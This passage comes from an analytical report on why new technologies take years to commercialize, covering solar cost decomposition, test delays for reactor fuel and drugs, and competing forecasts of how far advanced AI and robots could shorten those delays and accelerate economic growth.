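| Cost reduction per doubling of units built, without savings from bigger units | Larger | 0.33 |
| Technical lifetime | Shorter | 0.80 |
| Number of parts | Fewer | 0.77 |

The first three relationships are fairly weak, and their reported significance levels imply samples of about 35, 31 and 15 technologies. Cost trends at the extremes still differ widely. Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, whereas nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulphur from power-station smoke became more expensive.

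One likely reason is that small units provide more practice. A capacity of 1,000 megawatts takes one large reactor or 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels, and making that many panels means doubling cumulative production about 21 times after the first panel.

Wilson and colleagues also measured investment risk by cost overruns on 350 electricity projects. Risk tended to rise with plant size for hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to fall for wind and solar. A large solar farm consists of many small, standard units, so unit size seems to matter more than project size.

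The diffusion times start when a technology has 1% of its market. By then it is on sale, and most of the commercialization delay is over. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly a product spreads than of how long it takes to reach the market.

### Hardware and soft costs in solar power

The main obstacle can also change during a technology's life. Solar modules have become so cheap that soft costs, such as design, permitting and installation, now typically make up 35% to 64% of the cost of a solar energy system, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*.

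Finding out what made a system cheaper requires an equation for its cost. Suppose a panel costs M dollars and produces P watts, and a crew takes h hours to install it at an hourly wage of w. The cost per watt is

C = M/P + hw/P

At first the panel costs $400 and produces 200 watts, and the crew takes four hours to install it at $50 an hour. Hardware therefore costs $2.00 a watt and installation $1.00. Later the panel costs $200 and produces 400 watts, but the crew still takes four hours. Hardware and installation now each cost $0.50 a watt.

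Better hardware caused the entire $2.00 fall, even though a quarter of the savings were in installation costs. The crew did not improve at all. Installation became cheaper per watt because each panel produced more power.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, used logarithms to divide such a fall in cost among several causes, as in the earlier example of the concrete wall. For the panel, hardware cost per watt fell by a factor of four, with a factor of two from the panel's lower cost and another two from its higher output. Each therefore accounts for half of the $1.50 saved on hardware. Higher output also accounts for all of the 50 cents saved on installation, so its total is $1.25, against $0.75 for the panel's lower cost.

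Kavlak and her colleagues applied the method to solar modules, whose cost fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. Higher efficiency contributed 23% of the fall and cheaper materials other than silicon 21%. Larger factories contributed 8% of the fall before 2001 and 36% of the fall afterwards. A higher share of usable products, the factor they attributed mainly to practice on the factory floor, contributed 7% of the total fall.

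Research and larger factories therefore seem to explain more of solar's experience curve than repetition does, although a growing market helped pay for the research and the factories. Anyone using this method has to judge whether research or practice caused each technical improvement, and Kavlak and her colleagues acknowledge that practice may also have helped manufacturers use less silicon.

*Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution and the implications for solar energy cost trends* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to whole solar systems, which have become more than 99% cheaper since 1980. Improvements in soft technology, such as permitting practices and installation methods, accounted for only 10% to 15% of that fall in cost. Module efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut system costs by 17%. About two-fifths of that saving was in soft costs.

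Soft technology looks more important when costs are sorted by type. Berkeley Lab's *Direction and Rate of Technological Change* attributes about 30% of the fall in the cost of large American solar plants between 2010 and 2017 to labour and other soft costs. The shorter period and the type of plant may explain some of the difference.

Better solar modules spread around the world through trade, but improvements in soft technology, such as permitting and installation practices, mostly stayed in the country that made them. German soft costs are about half the American ones, and countries that did well on soft technology 20 years ago still do. This looks like institutional friction, but soft costs also include wages and depend on installers' skill. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the line between hardware and soft costs. MIT's *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment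 Dynamics* (2020) counts labour inside the module factory as hardware, because the module arrives at the site finished.

### Slow-acting faults and the harm they do

Complexity, customization and unit size don't explain why a pill takes so long to reach the market. The nine cases suggest two more features: how long it takes to learn whether a product is safe, and how much harm a failure does.

These features matter most in combination. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of wearing out early, and finding out takes ten years. If selling it now would bring benefits of $10 million a year, waiting costs $100 million. Selling at once is then worthwhile as long as an early failure would do less than $1 billion of damage. A maker of solar panels can sell first and replace the bad ones, which a maker of reactor fuel can't do. Even a harmful fault need not delay a product much if it appears within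 minutes, as most severe allergic reactions to a vaccine do.

| Case | Product | Time to reveal the main faults | Harm from a failure | Obstacle reduced | What then held things up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War production | Complex, standardized | Days to months | A crew | Lack of money and orders | Practice, new equipment, design changes |
| Coated-particle fuel | Tiny, standardized | Years | Possible release of radiation | Doubt that good fuel was possible | Irradiation, examination, remaking the kernels |
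| Covid-19 vaccines | Small, standardized | Weeks to months | Illness in healthy people | Lack of money, waits between steps | Counting infections, expanding factories |
| Reactors in different countries | Complex, partly customized | Decades | Possible release of radiation | No single one | Site work, licensing or politics, depending on the country |
| US reactor pilot programme | Small but complex | Years at full power | Low in a zero-power test | The usual licence for test reactors | Full-power testing, commercial licensing |
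| Enhanced geothermal power | Repeated wells, adapted to the rock | Years | Mostly financial | Lack of capital | Power lines, evidence on how long the rock stays hot |
| Cellulosic ethanol | Complex, adapted to the raw material | Months | Mostly financial | Lack of buyers | Unreliable equipment for solids |
| Electric motors | Simple, in customized factories | Days to months | Low | Lack of a good motor | Factory layout, power prices |
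| AI-designed drugs | Small, standardized | Weeks to years | Illness or death | Slow search for molecules | Human trials, badly chosen targets |

Some small, standardized products also faced long delays. Fuel particles and drug molecules took years to test. Electric motors were simple, safe and reliable, but most of their benefit came only with new factories. Cars are a similar exception in Wilson's data. Each one is fairly small, but they spread slowly because they needed new roads and changes in how people lived.

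If the motor and the factory were classified together, electrification would count as customized, and its slow adoption would fit the scheme. This flexibility is a weakness because an analyst who already knows the outcome can choose the boundary that fits it. The ratings in the table are judgements open to the same bias.

### Three objections

Large or complex technologies sometimes spread quickly. Schmidt puts combined-cycle gas turbines in the most complex group, but they spread through Britain within five years of the end of its moratorium. American yards also built Liberty ships quickly during the Second World War. Making units larger can also lower costs. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which bigger plants explained almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. A standard design with steady orders may therefore offset much of the disadvantage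 of size.

Unit size may also be a proxy for another cause, such as regulation. Wilson's comparison covers one pair of measures at a time, and expensive units also tend to have more parts and last longer. If governments also regulate large plants more strictly, the data can't show which of these factors slows them down.

Benson compared reactors within the same country, where the rules are at least similar, and found that a twentyfold increase in power still lengthened construction by 69%. Size therefore seems to have a modest effect of its own. Chip factories are also large, but builders finish them much faster than reactors. Drugs, by contrast, are small but heavily regulated. How strictly a technology is tested is more closely related to the harm it could cause than to its size.

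The third objection is that the records leave out failed technologies, because a product that never reaches half its market has no diffusion time. Suppose half of all small technologies spread in 15 years and the rest disappear, while governments keep every large one alive until it spreads in 30. Small technologies would spread twice as fast in the records, but an investor choosing one in advance would have an even chance of picking one that disappears. Leaving out failures could also make large technologies look better than they are, because many large projects fail too. Nobody can tell which effect is stronger without a list of technologies drawn up before their results were known.

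### Predictions for technologies not yet built

A new kind of LED lamp is simple and does little harm if it fails, so its main delay would probably come from raising money and building large factories. Lack of know-how would be the main delay for a complex plant adapted to each site, and testing would be the main delay for an implant that must last 20 years in the body. A machine that is useful only in a rebuilt factory would have to wait for companies to invest in rebuilding.

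Small modular reactors, which developers hope to make in factories, are harder to classify. Schmidt suggests that, ideally, they would move nuclear power from the worst position in the scheme towards the middle. If developers sell one design many times, costs should fall faster than they have for large reactors. But a new fuel or alloy would still need years of testing, because it ages no faster in a small reactor. Regulators might accept a shorter test, since the core contains less radioactive material and an accident would therefore probably do less harm.

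Such predictions are more useful for identifying the likely obstacle than for estimating how long it will last. Knowing a technology's unit size reduces the typical error in a guess at its learning rate by about 18% (R² = 0.33) and at its diffusion time by about 12% (R² = 0.22). Both figures come from the technologies used to fit the relationship, so the improvement for a new technology would probably be smaller.

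A technology's position can also change. Early wind turbines varied with local conditions, but manufacturers later settled on standard platforms that needed only small adjustments, such as a different blade coating for deserts. But Malhotra and Schmidt warn that complex or customized technologies may get cheaper much more slowly worldwide than they did in their first local market. Fervo's drilling costs in Utah, for example, may be a poor guide to the cost of the first wells in different rock.

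## The case that an intelligence could remove most of the delay

People did most of the thinking in all nine cases, so the cases aren't direct evidence of what an AI much more capable than any person would change. Several writers expect such an AI to remove most of the delay, including much of the part that looks physical. They expect p, the share of the critical path that gets faster in the speed-up formula, to grow with the AI's ability, because a capable enough AI could replace some steps altogether.

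### Thinking in place of testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

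Proponents of this view think a sufficiently intelligent AI would also find ways to spend less time on experiments. Sometimes existing observations already contain the answer. Many quick, unreliable tests can replace a slow, reliable one, and a single experiment can test several things at once if the results are easy to separate. Better tools can also save time. For example, instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one at a time, an AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all.

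Human researchers have already shortened some delays by improving their methods. The Human Genome Project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods. The project saved only 13% of its schedule, but a team with those methods from the start might have needed only a few years. However, reading DNA has no step like burn-up in reactor fuel, which has to run its full course in each particle.

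Yudkowsky and Soares give general relativity as an example of a theory that hardly needed a new test. Astronomers confirmed it during an eclipse in 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Careful thinkers could therefore tell before the eclipse that Einstein was right.

The designers of coated-particle fuel, however, had no equivalent of the Mercury data for the bond between two of the fuel's layers. They had to test complete particles to discover that the bond mattered. An AI could list and check many more possible faults than a human team, so the dispute is partly about how often its list would omit the real fault.

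Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest skipping some tests by building a device that works whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose a plant would bring $10 million a year in benefits, and a five-year test would show whether it needs a second containment shell costing $20 million. Waiting for the result costs $50 million, so adding the shell and skipping the test is cheaper. This works only when the designers know what might go wrong and can afford to guard against it, so it would not work for a pill with an unknown side effect.

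### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a more moderate view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much a task gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same, and calls this gain the marginal returns to intelligence. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Progress in biology is similarly limited by the supply of good data, the time that experiments on cells and animals take, and the rules for human trials. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

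Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new method of measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than long searches. Many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

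Making discoveries more often is different from bringing each one to patients sooner. Suppose biologists make one major discovery a year and each takes five years to reach patients. After ten years, five are in use. If biologists made ten discoveries a year, 50 would be in use, although each would still take five years. But if each took ten years, none would be in use by then.

Amodei's forecast therefore also depends on short trials, and he expects a good drug to take about a year from start to finish. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug twice as good as rentosertib would need about 80 patients in phase 3 instead of 320. At the earlier recruitment rate, enrolment would take 5 months instead of 19. Each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment, so the trial would take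 17 months instead of 31.

He also thinks regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in about two months instead of nine, which is roughly the time from Moderna's first human dose to its authorization. In the earlier example of a vaccine trial with 20,000 people on placebo, investigators would have seen about 36 infections in the placebo group by 60 days after the first dose, and about two among the vaccinated if the vaccine was 95% effective. That difference is convincing evidence that the vaccine works. But there would have been no time for smaller trials first, and the safety follow-up would have lasted one month after the second dose instead of two.

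However, this case assumes large benefits. AI-discovered drugs have so far done no better than other drugs in phase 2 trials, where a large benefit should first become visible.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he imagines AI staying only a bit smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why progress would stop there. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will probably help build better AI, but that decreasing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

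### AI-directed workers and robots that build robots

Firms gain production know-how by producing, so it may seem the hardest thing for an AI to supply. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that some workers and firms already have far more of it than others. An AI that watched each worker through a camera could pass on the methods of the best. Hadshar and Davidson multiply three rough estimates:

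| Source of the gain | Physical output multiplied by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to manual work |

The product is 12, rounded to about 10. Some historical evidence supports the idea. French cotton mills with the same basic machines differed widely in productivity, and American aircraft plants raised output in wartime with methods that car makers had used for decades.

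Multiplying the three figures probably counts some gains twice, because top firms have better workers and equipment as well as better managers. Extra workers also need machines and materials. The notes to *The Industrial Explosion* give a range of 1.7 to 3.7 for the gain from better-run firms. Multiplying the low end by 1.5 for better workers, and assuming no gain from extra workers, gives a factor of 2.6. But if a few workers are many times better than average, as one critic suggests, the gain from copying them could be larger than Hadshar and Davidson assume.

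Robots would eventually do the manual work too, including building more robots. Two calculations suggest that the number of robots could then double in about a year. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment they used, so replacing them would take about two years' output. Better management by AI might make the replacement two to four times as fast.

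The other calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it works day and night at twice an average worker's pace, it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Building robots at that scale would also require new factories, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years, but doing without human office staff could then halve it. Hadshar and Davidson call these estimates tentative, and their appendix ends with a looser figure of "a few years".

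Both calculations assume that all output goes into more robots and factories. One author acknowledged in the online discussion that people now consume about 80% of output, and that doubling would take five times as long if they continued to. A doubling time of five years is not much shorter than the six years the world's robots most recently took to double. A small robot industry could grow faster than that for a while by buying parts from the rest of the economy.

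Later doublings should come sooner because cheaper robots are quicker to build. Hadshar and Davidson collected estimates of how many times production must double for cost to halve. The last column gives these estimates as learning rates.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
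| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |

The figure for robots comes from an investment firm that did not publish its data. The figures for chips and the whole economy are based on research spending instead of units produced, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would then take 4.5 years at a learning rate of 20%. They would take 8.4 years at 4%, the rate for American wartime unit costs after allowing for the time trend. How much production itself lowers cost changes the timing by a few years, but growth would be very fast either way.

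Readers of the note also argued about whether an AI would learn faster from each unit. The author first answered that learning ten times as much per robot would be a one-time gain. At a 20% learning rate, it would cut the cost by about half, and the curve would continue as before. A critic replied that modern engineers can get a rope bridge right on the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author granted that an AI might discover a similarly large improvement in how to learn.

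The bridge is a favourable example, because engineers can measure a rope's strength and calculate the load. The designers of the solids-processing plants that RAND studied had no theory for calculating how damp, gritty material would behave in a conveyor. An AI might develop one, but it would need measurements of how such materials behave in large equipment.

### How an input-output table gives a growth rate

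In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast output could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, though he thinks today's systems are not close to it. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other, along with tables of the equipment each industry holds. He then applies mathematics by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy could expand.

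An imaginary economy with two industries shows how this works. Each machine in a steel mill makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine works makes 2 new machines a year, and every new machine contains 2 tonnes of steel. If the economy has 100 machines, the best split is 50 in each industry. The mills make 200 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the works to make 100 machines, so the economy doubles in a year. With 60 machines in the mills and 40 in the works, it would make only 80 new machines and have steel left over.

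If every machine needs a human operator, new machines stand idle until there are more people to run them. Robot operators remove that limit. Suppose an economy has enough resources to add 100 machines without robots in the first year. If a robot takes 1% as many resources to make as the machine it runs, the economy can add 99 machines with robots. If a robot takes 10% as many, it can still add 91.

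Binder calculated how fast output could double across 402 American industries, using tables from 2017. The doubling time was roughly a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction time. Robots and chips made up so little of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changed the result. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

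The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy mostly makes things for people to consume. Suppose 80 of the 100 machines make shoes, and people want the same number of shoes as before. The other 20 make steel and machines, and so do all the new ones.

| Year | Machines making steel and machines | Machines making shoes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
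| 2 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The total doubles in about two and a half years, then doubles again in about one and a half. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, from Binder's longer series, finds a similar pattern with 71 real industries. Energy production, the slowest essential industry to expand, doubles in about four years and then again in about two.

Some work might still need people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. These remaining tasks matter more in weak-link models, in which the slowest task limits total output.

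### Copying old technology and developing new technology

The main objection to using Binder's result here is that the economy he models only makes more of what American industry was already making in 2017. He assumes this deliberately, to keep the estimate conservative, but it means the tables have no entry for a five-year test or for a process that nobody has yet got to work.

Suppose the steelmakers in the two-industry economy want to sell a new alloy that needs a five-year creep test. During the test the economy grows 32-fold using only the old steel, but this growth does not shorten the test. Similarly, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker on $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. Investors would rush to finance such a robot once it worked, but they would have less reason to finance a first-of-a-kind plant with a 30% chance of working.

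A much richer economy could still shorten the delay by paying for many tests at once. In the earlier drug example, a firm that tested candidates one at a time waited an average of 25 years for an approval. If it tested 40 together and their failures were independent, it would have a 99% chance of at least one approval after seven years. For coated-particle fuel, enough test reactors and staff could in principle have cut the delay from 17.3 years towards the physical minimum of two. Hadshar and Davidson similarly expect some technologies to speed up only after industry has expanded, because researchers lack the equipment for their experiments.

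The growth Binder describes would therefore remove much of the delay caused by scarce money and equipment, even for new technologies, but it would not shorten the last seven years for the drug or the last two for the fuel.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, makes the larger claim that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that is right, the objection about old technology is much weaker. But the claim depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which input-output tables can't show.

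### Competition between governments

Growth that is physically possible may not happen. Grilo objected in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's analyses "say very little about its likelihood". People who accept that AI might automate most work still disagree about how likely explosive growth is. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one participant put the chance at 65% and the other at 10% to 20%.

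Binder agrees that regulation would slow the robots down, but he thinks competition would stop governments from restricting them for long. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. When output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would also have to keep every other country from building robots.

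Nuclear power gives some reason to doubt that competition between countries would quickly lead them to change their rules. China has long built reactors faster than the United States, yet the US government did not open a faster route for private test reactors until 2025. Binder could reply that the pressure to change the rules was weaker because faster reactors were worth far less to a country than an economy that doubles every year.

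Competition also puts less pressure on rules about which products firms may sell than on rules about how firms make them. A country that skips drug trials can sell a new drug at home sooner, but other countries can refuse to import it, and any slow-acting harm would show up first in the country's own patients. A government that stopped requiring long irradiation tests for a new reactor fuel would get the fuel sooner, but its engineers would not know how long the fuel lasts.

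## The case that most of the delay would remain

Most writers who expect slow change accept that AI will become very capable. They argue that other factors will then determine how fast change happens, but they disagree about which ones.

### Learning from use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each with its own speed limit. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades.

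Access to a tool can spread much faster than serious use of it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites figures suggesting that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He compares the changes firms still have to make to the rebuilding of factories around electric motors.

Narayanan also thinks adoption limits product development. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because many unusual situations arise on real roads.

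Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that driverless cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. The formula used for reactor fuel puts the requirement at about 300 million miles without a death. A trial fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 60 years. A fleet of 10,000 would need about seven months, but the regulator may not want 10,000 cars on the road before seeing the evidence.

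Hospitals have a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor studied attempts to predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and Prospect reports that these attempts often fail in real use. A program might fail, for instance, because it had learned from old records that patients on antibiotics often have sepsis. It would score well on those records but be useless to a doctor who had not yet suspected an infection.

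This part of the case rests on testing time, most of which can be shortened by testing in parallel with more cars or more hospitals. The argument about adoption rests on institutional friction, and the history of electric motors supports it less than it seems to. Some owners kept old factories because rebuilding would not have paid. If AI offered much larger savings than motors did, more firms would have reason to reorganise immediately.

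The word "normal" has caused some confusion. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan has described a future in which AI advises chief executives on most of their big decisions. In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI's effect on society depends more on barriers to deployment than on capability. Their forecast of slow change therefore doesn't require AI to stay below human level. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that they understate AI's impact. That dispute is more about how large the effects will be than how long they will take.

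### Institutions under pressure

The economist Tyler Cowen puts more weight on slow human institutions. On his blog, Marginal Revolution, he argued in 2025 that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets more productive, and that slow-changing sectors tend to become a larger part of the economy. He expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Raising annual growth from 2% to 2.5% would make people about 22% richer after 40 years than they would otherwise be, a large gain but far smaller than if the economy doubled every year.

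The best objection is that institutions have moved fast under pressure, as with Covid vaccines and the reactor pilot programme. If AI made delay much more expensive, governments would have a strong reason to move fast in other areas too.

Cowen's defenders can reply that these programmes covered very few products, and that a government can't move every product to the front of the queue.

Faster invention could even lengthen the queue for regulatory approval. Suppose a regulator receives 50 applications a year and decides on all of them. If AI doubles the number of applications and the regulator works no faster, the backlog reaches 200 after four years, and a new applicant then waits four years for a decision. AI could also help review the applications, if the law allowed it and the public trusted the result. Cowen's conclusion therefore depends on a guess that governments will be slow to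 use AI themselves.

### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. The gain from AI then depends on how many of the tasks it performs, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Let p be the share of research spending that goes on tasks AI performs, and s the factor by which it makes them cheaper. In its simplest form, his result for the gain in progress per dollar is

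G = [(1 − p) + p·s^(−b)]^(−1/b)

The strength of the bottlenecks, b, lies between 0 and 1. When b is low, plenty of one task can largely make up for a shortage of another. At b = 1 it can't, and the equation becomes the earlier speed-up formula, with shares of spending replacing shares of the critical path.

In an earlier study, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their median estimate implies a b of about 1/2. The estimates are based on differences between the people on research teams, so they may not hold for machines.

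The next table applies the formula to two fields. The values of p are round guesses.

| Field | p | Gain if AI makes its tasks 10 times cheaper (b = 1/2) | Gain if its tasks cost nothing (b = 1/2) | Gain if its tasks cost nothing (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Software | 0.9 | 6.8 | 100 | 10 |

For drugs, even free and unlimited AI would less than triple progress per dollar. Part of that gain would come from running more trials. If trials take 60% of the budget, a firm that no longer pays for design and analysis could spend the savings on trials and run about 1.7 times as many. The rest depends on the assumption that abundant design partly makes up for scarce trials, for instance because each trial tests a better molecule.

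However, the saved money would not make any one trial much shorter. Jones's model measures how much progress a budget buys, so a 2.8-fold gain could mean nearly three times as many new drugs, each taking almost as long as before. His pessimism, when applied to drugs, is based on how long testing takes.

Jones's model allows large gains, but they depend much more on the range of tasks AI can do than on how well it does a few of them. With b at 1/2, a tenfold gain requires AI to take over tasks that account for at least 68% of spending. If AI became infinitely good at everything research machines do now and at 90% of what researchers do, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. If it took over only 25% of the researchers' tasks instead of 90%, progress could be at most 4 times as fast.

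One can object that the list of tasks isn't fixed, since a clever enough AI might make some experiments unnecessary, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Jones points out that a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. But people still had to decide what to calculate. An AI that could also make those decisions would raise p, and the formula allows very large gains when p is close to 1.

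Duraisamy reaches a similar position by dividing what slows research into thinking, routine labour, experiments, capital and verification. For aviation, he supposes that AI could address only 30% of the delay, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.4. This conclusion rests partly on testing time and partly on capital, and the argument from capital looks weaker. If an economy full of robots could remove another 30% of the original delay by building prototypes and production lines cheaply, the limit would rise to 2.5. Tests and certification would then account for most of the remaining delay.

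### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same kind of reasoning to the American economy. They call a task a weak link if the economy can't do without it and can't easily replace it with more of something else. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share c of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

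(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%, since software is about 2% of the economy. Knowledge workers' tasks make up about a third of the economy, and perfecting all of them would raise output by only 19%.

Their full model adds feedback. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Machines take over research tasks in the same way as other work. The March 2026 draft runs this model with two rates of improvement. In the slow scenario, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. In the fast scenario, they improve 9.5 points a year faster, as in the computer industry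 since 1987. People improve by 0.5% a year in both.

In the slow scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above what it would have been if growth had stayed constant. In the fast scenario, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being usable at that date. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give slightly higher results, with an income gain of 15% in the slow scenario and growth reaching 13% a year in the fast one.

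Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. In the slow scenario, the share makes almost no difference for 75 years. Growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if people must always do 3% of tasks, it eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

The least reliable input is the past pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had gone half as fast, the minimum estimate of the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slow scenario depends on that lead, so an error in ChatGPT's judgement could change the forecast substantially.

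### If automation stops being gradual

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that machines will keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical rate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objected to a January draft in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. He argued that researchers would have strong incentives to work on whichever tasks were holding growth back, but in the model every new idea helps all tasks in the same general way. The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers that firms can add by buying more computers.

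The March draft's fast scenario addresses part of this criticism by assuming that machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have. It still doesn't allow for research to be directed at the worst bottlenecks. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

Peter McCluskey makes a simpler objection in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. People would then no longer be the weak links, so it would hardly matter how badly the economy copes with a shortage of human labour. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, limited by factors such as energy.

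Jones and Tonetti's model would produce a similar result if they accepted McCluskey's date for when robots become good enough, so the disagreement is about that date. McCluskey's main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, and he expects the trend to carry over to physical work. Jones gives self-driving cars as a counterexample. Their development has taken more than 20 years since a well-known driverless race in 2005, even though driving is a single task and received heavy investment. But the early self-driving projects did not have today's general-purpose AI, so their slow progress may be a poor guide to the next 20 years.

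The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that need people, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night. The model omits an important source of commercialization delay, which is steps that take time but little work. Reactor fuel, for example, sits in a test reactor for years, mostly without anyone working on it. The model's conclusion depends on skills that machines don't yet have, so production know-how is the closest match among the three causes of delay. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a related essay by Jones, adds organisational and political change to the possible weak links.

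The delay for a particular technology could also become much shorter while the whole economy grows slowly. A cure for a rare cancer could reach patients five years sooner without visibly affecting national income.

### One technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests a way round this problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes three steps:

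1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long this AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's study of energy after AGI. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks.

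To show that people can plan a technology far ahead, Epoch AI cites the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI concedes that it chose successful examples. The example also shows the method's main weakness for this report, because Tsiolkovsky was right about what was possible but his calculation didn't show how long it would take.

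Another objection is that people can't predict what a superintelligent AI would do. Epoch AI replies that they can start by considering a weaker one. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, the reasons would at least show which extra abilities mattered.

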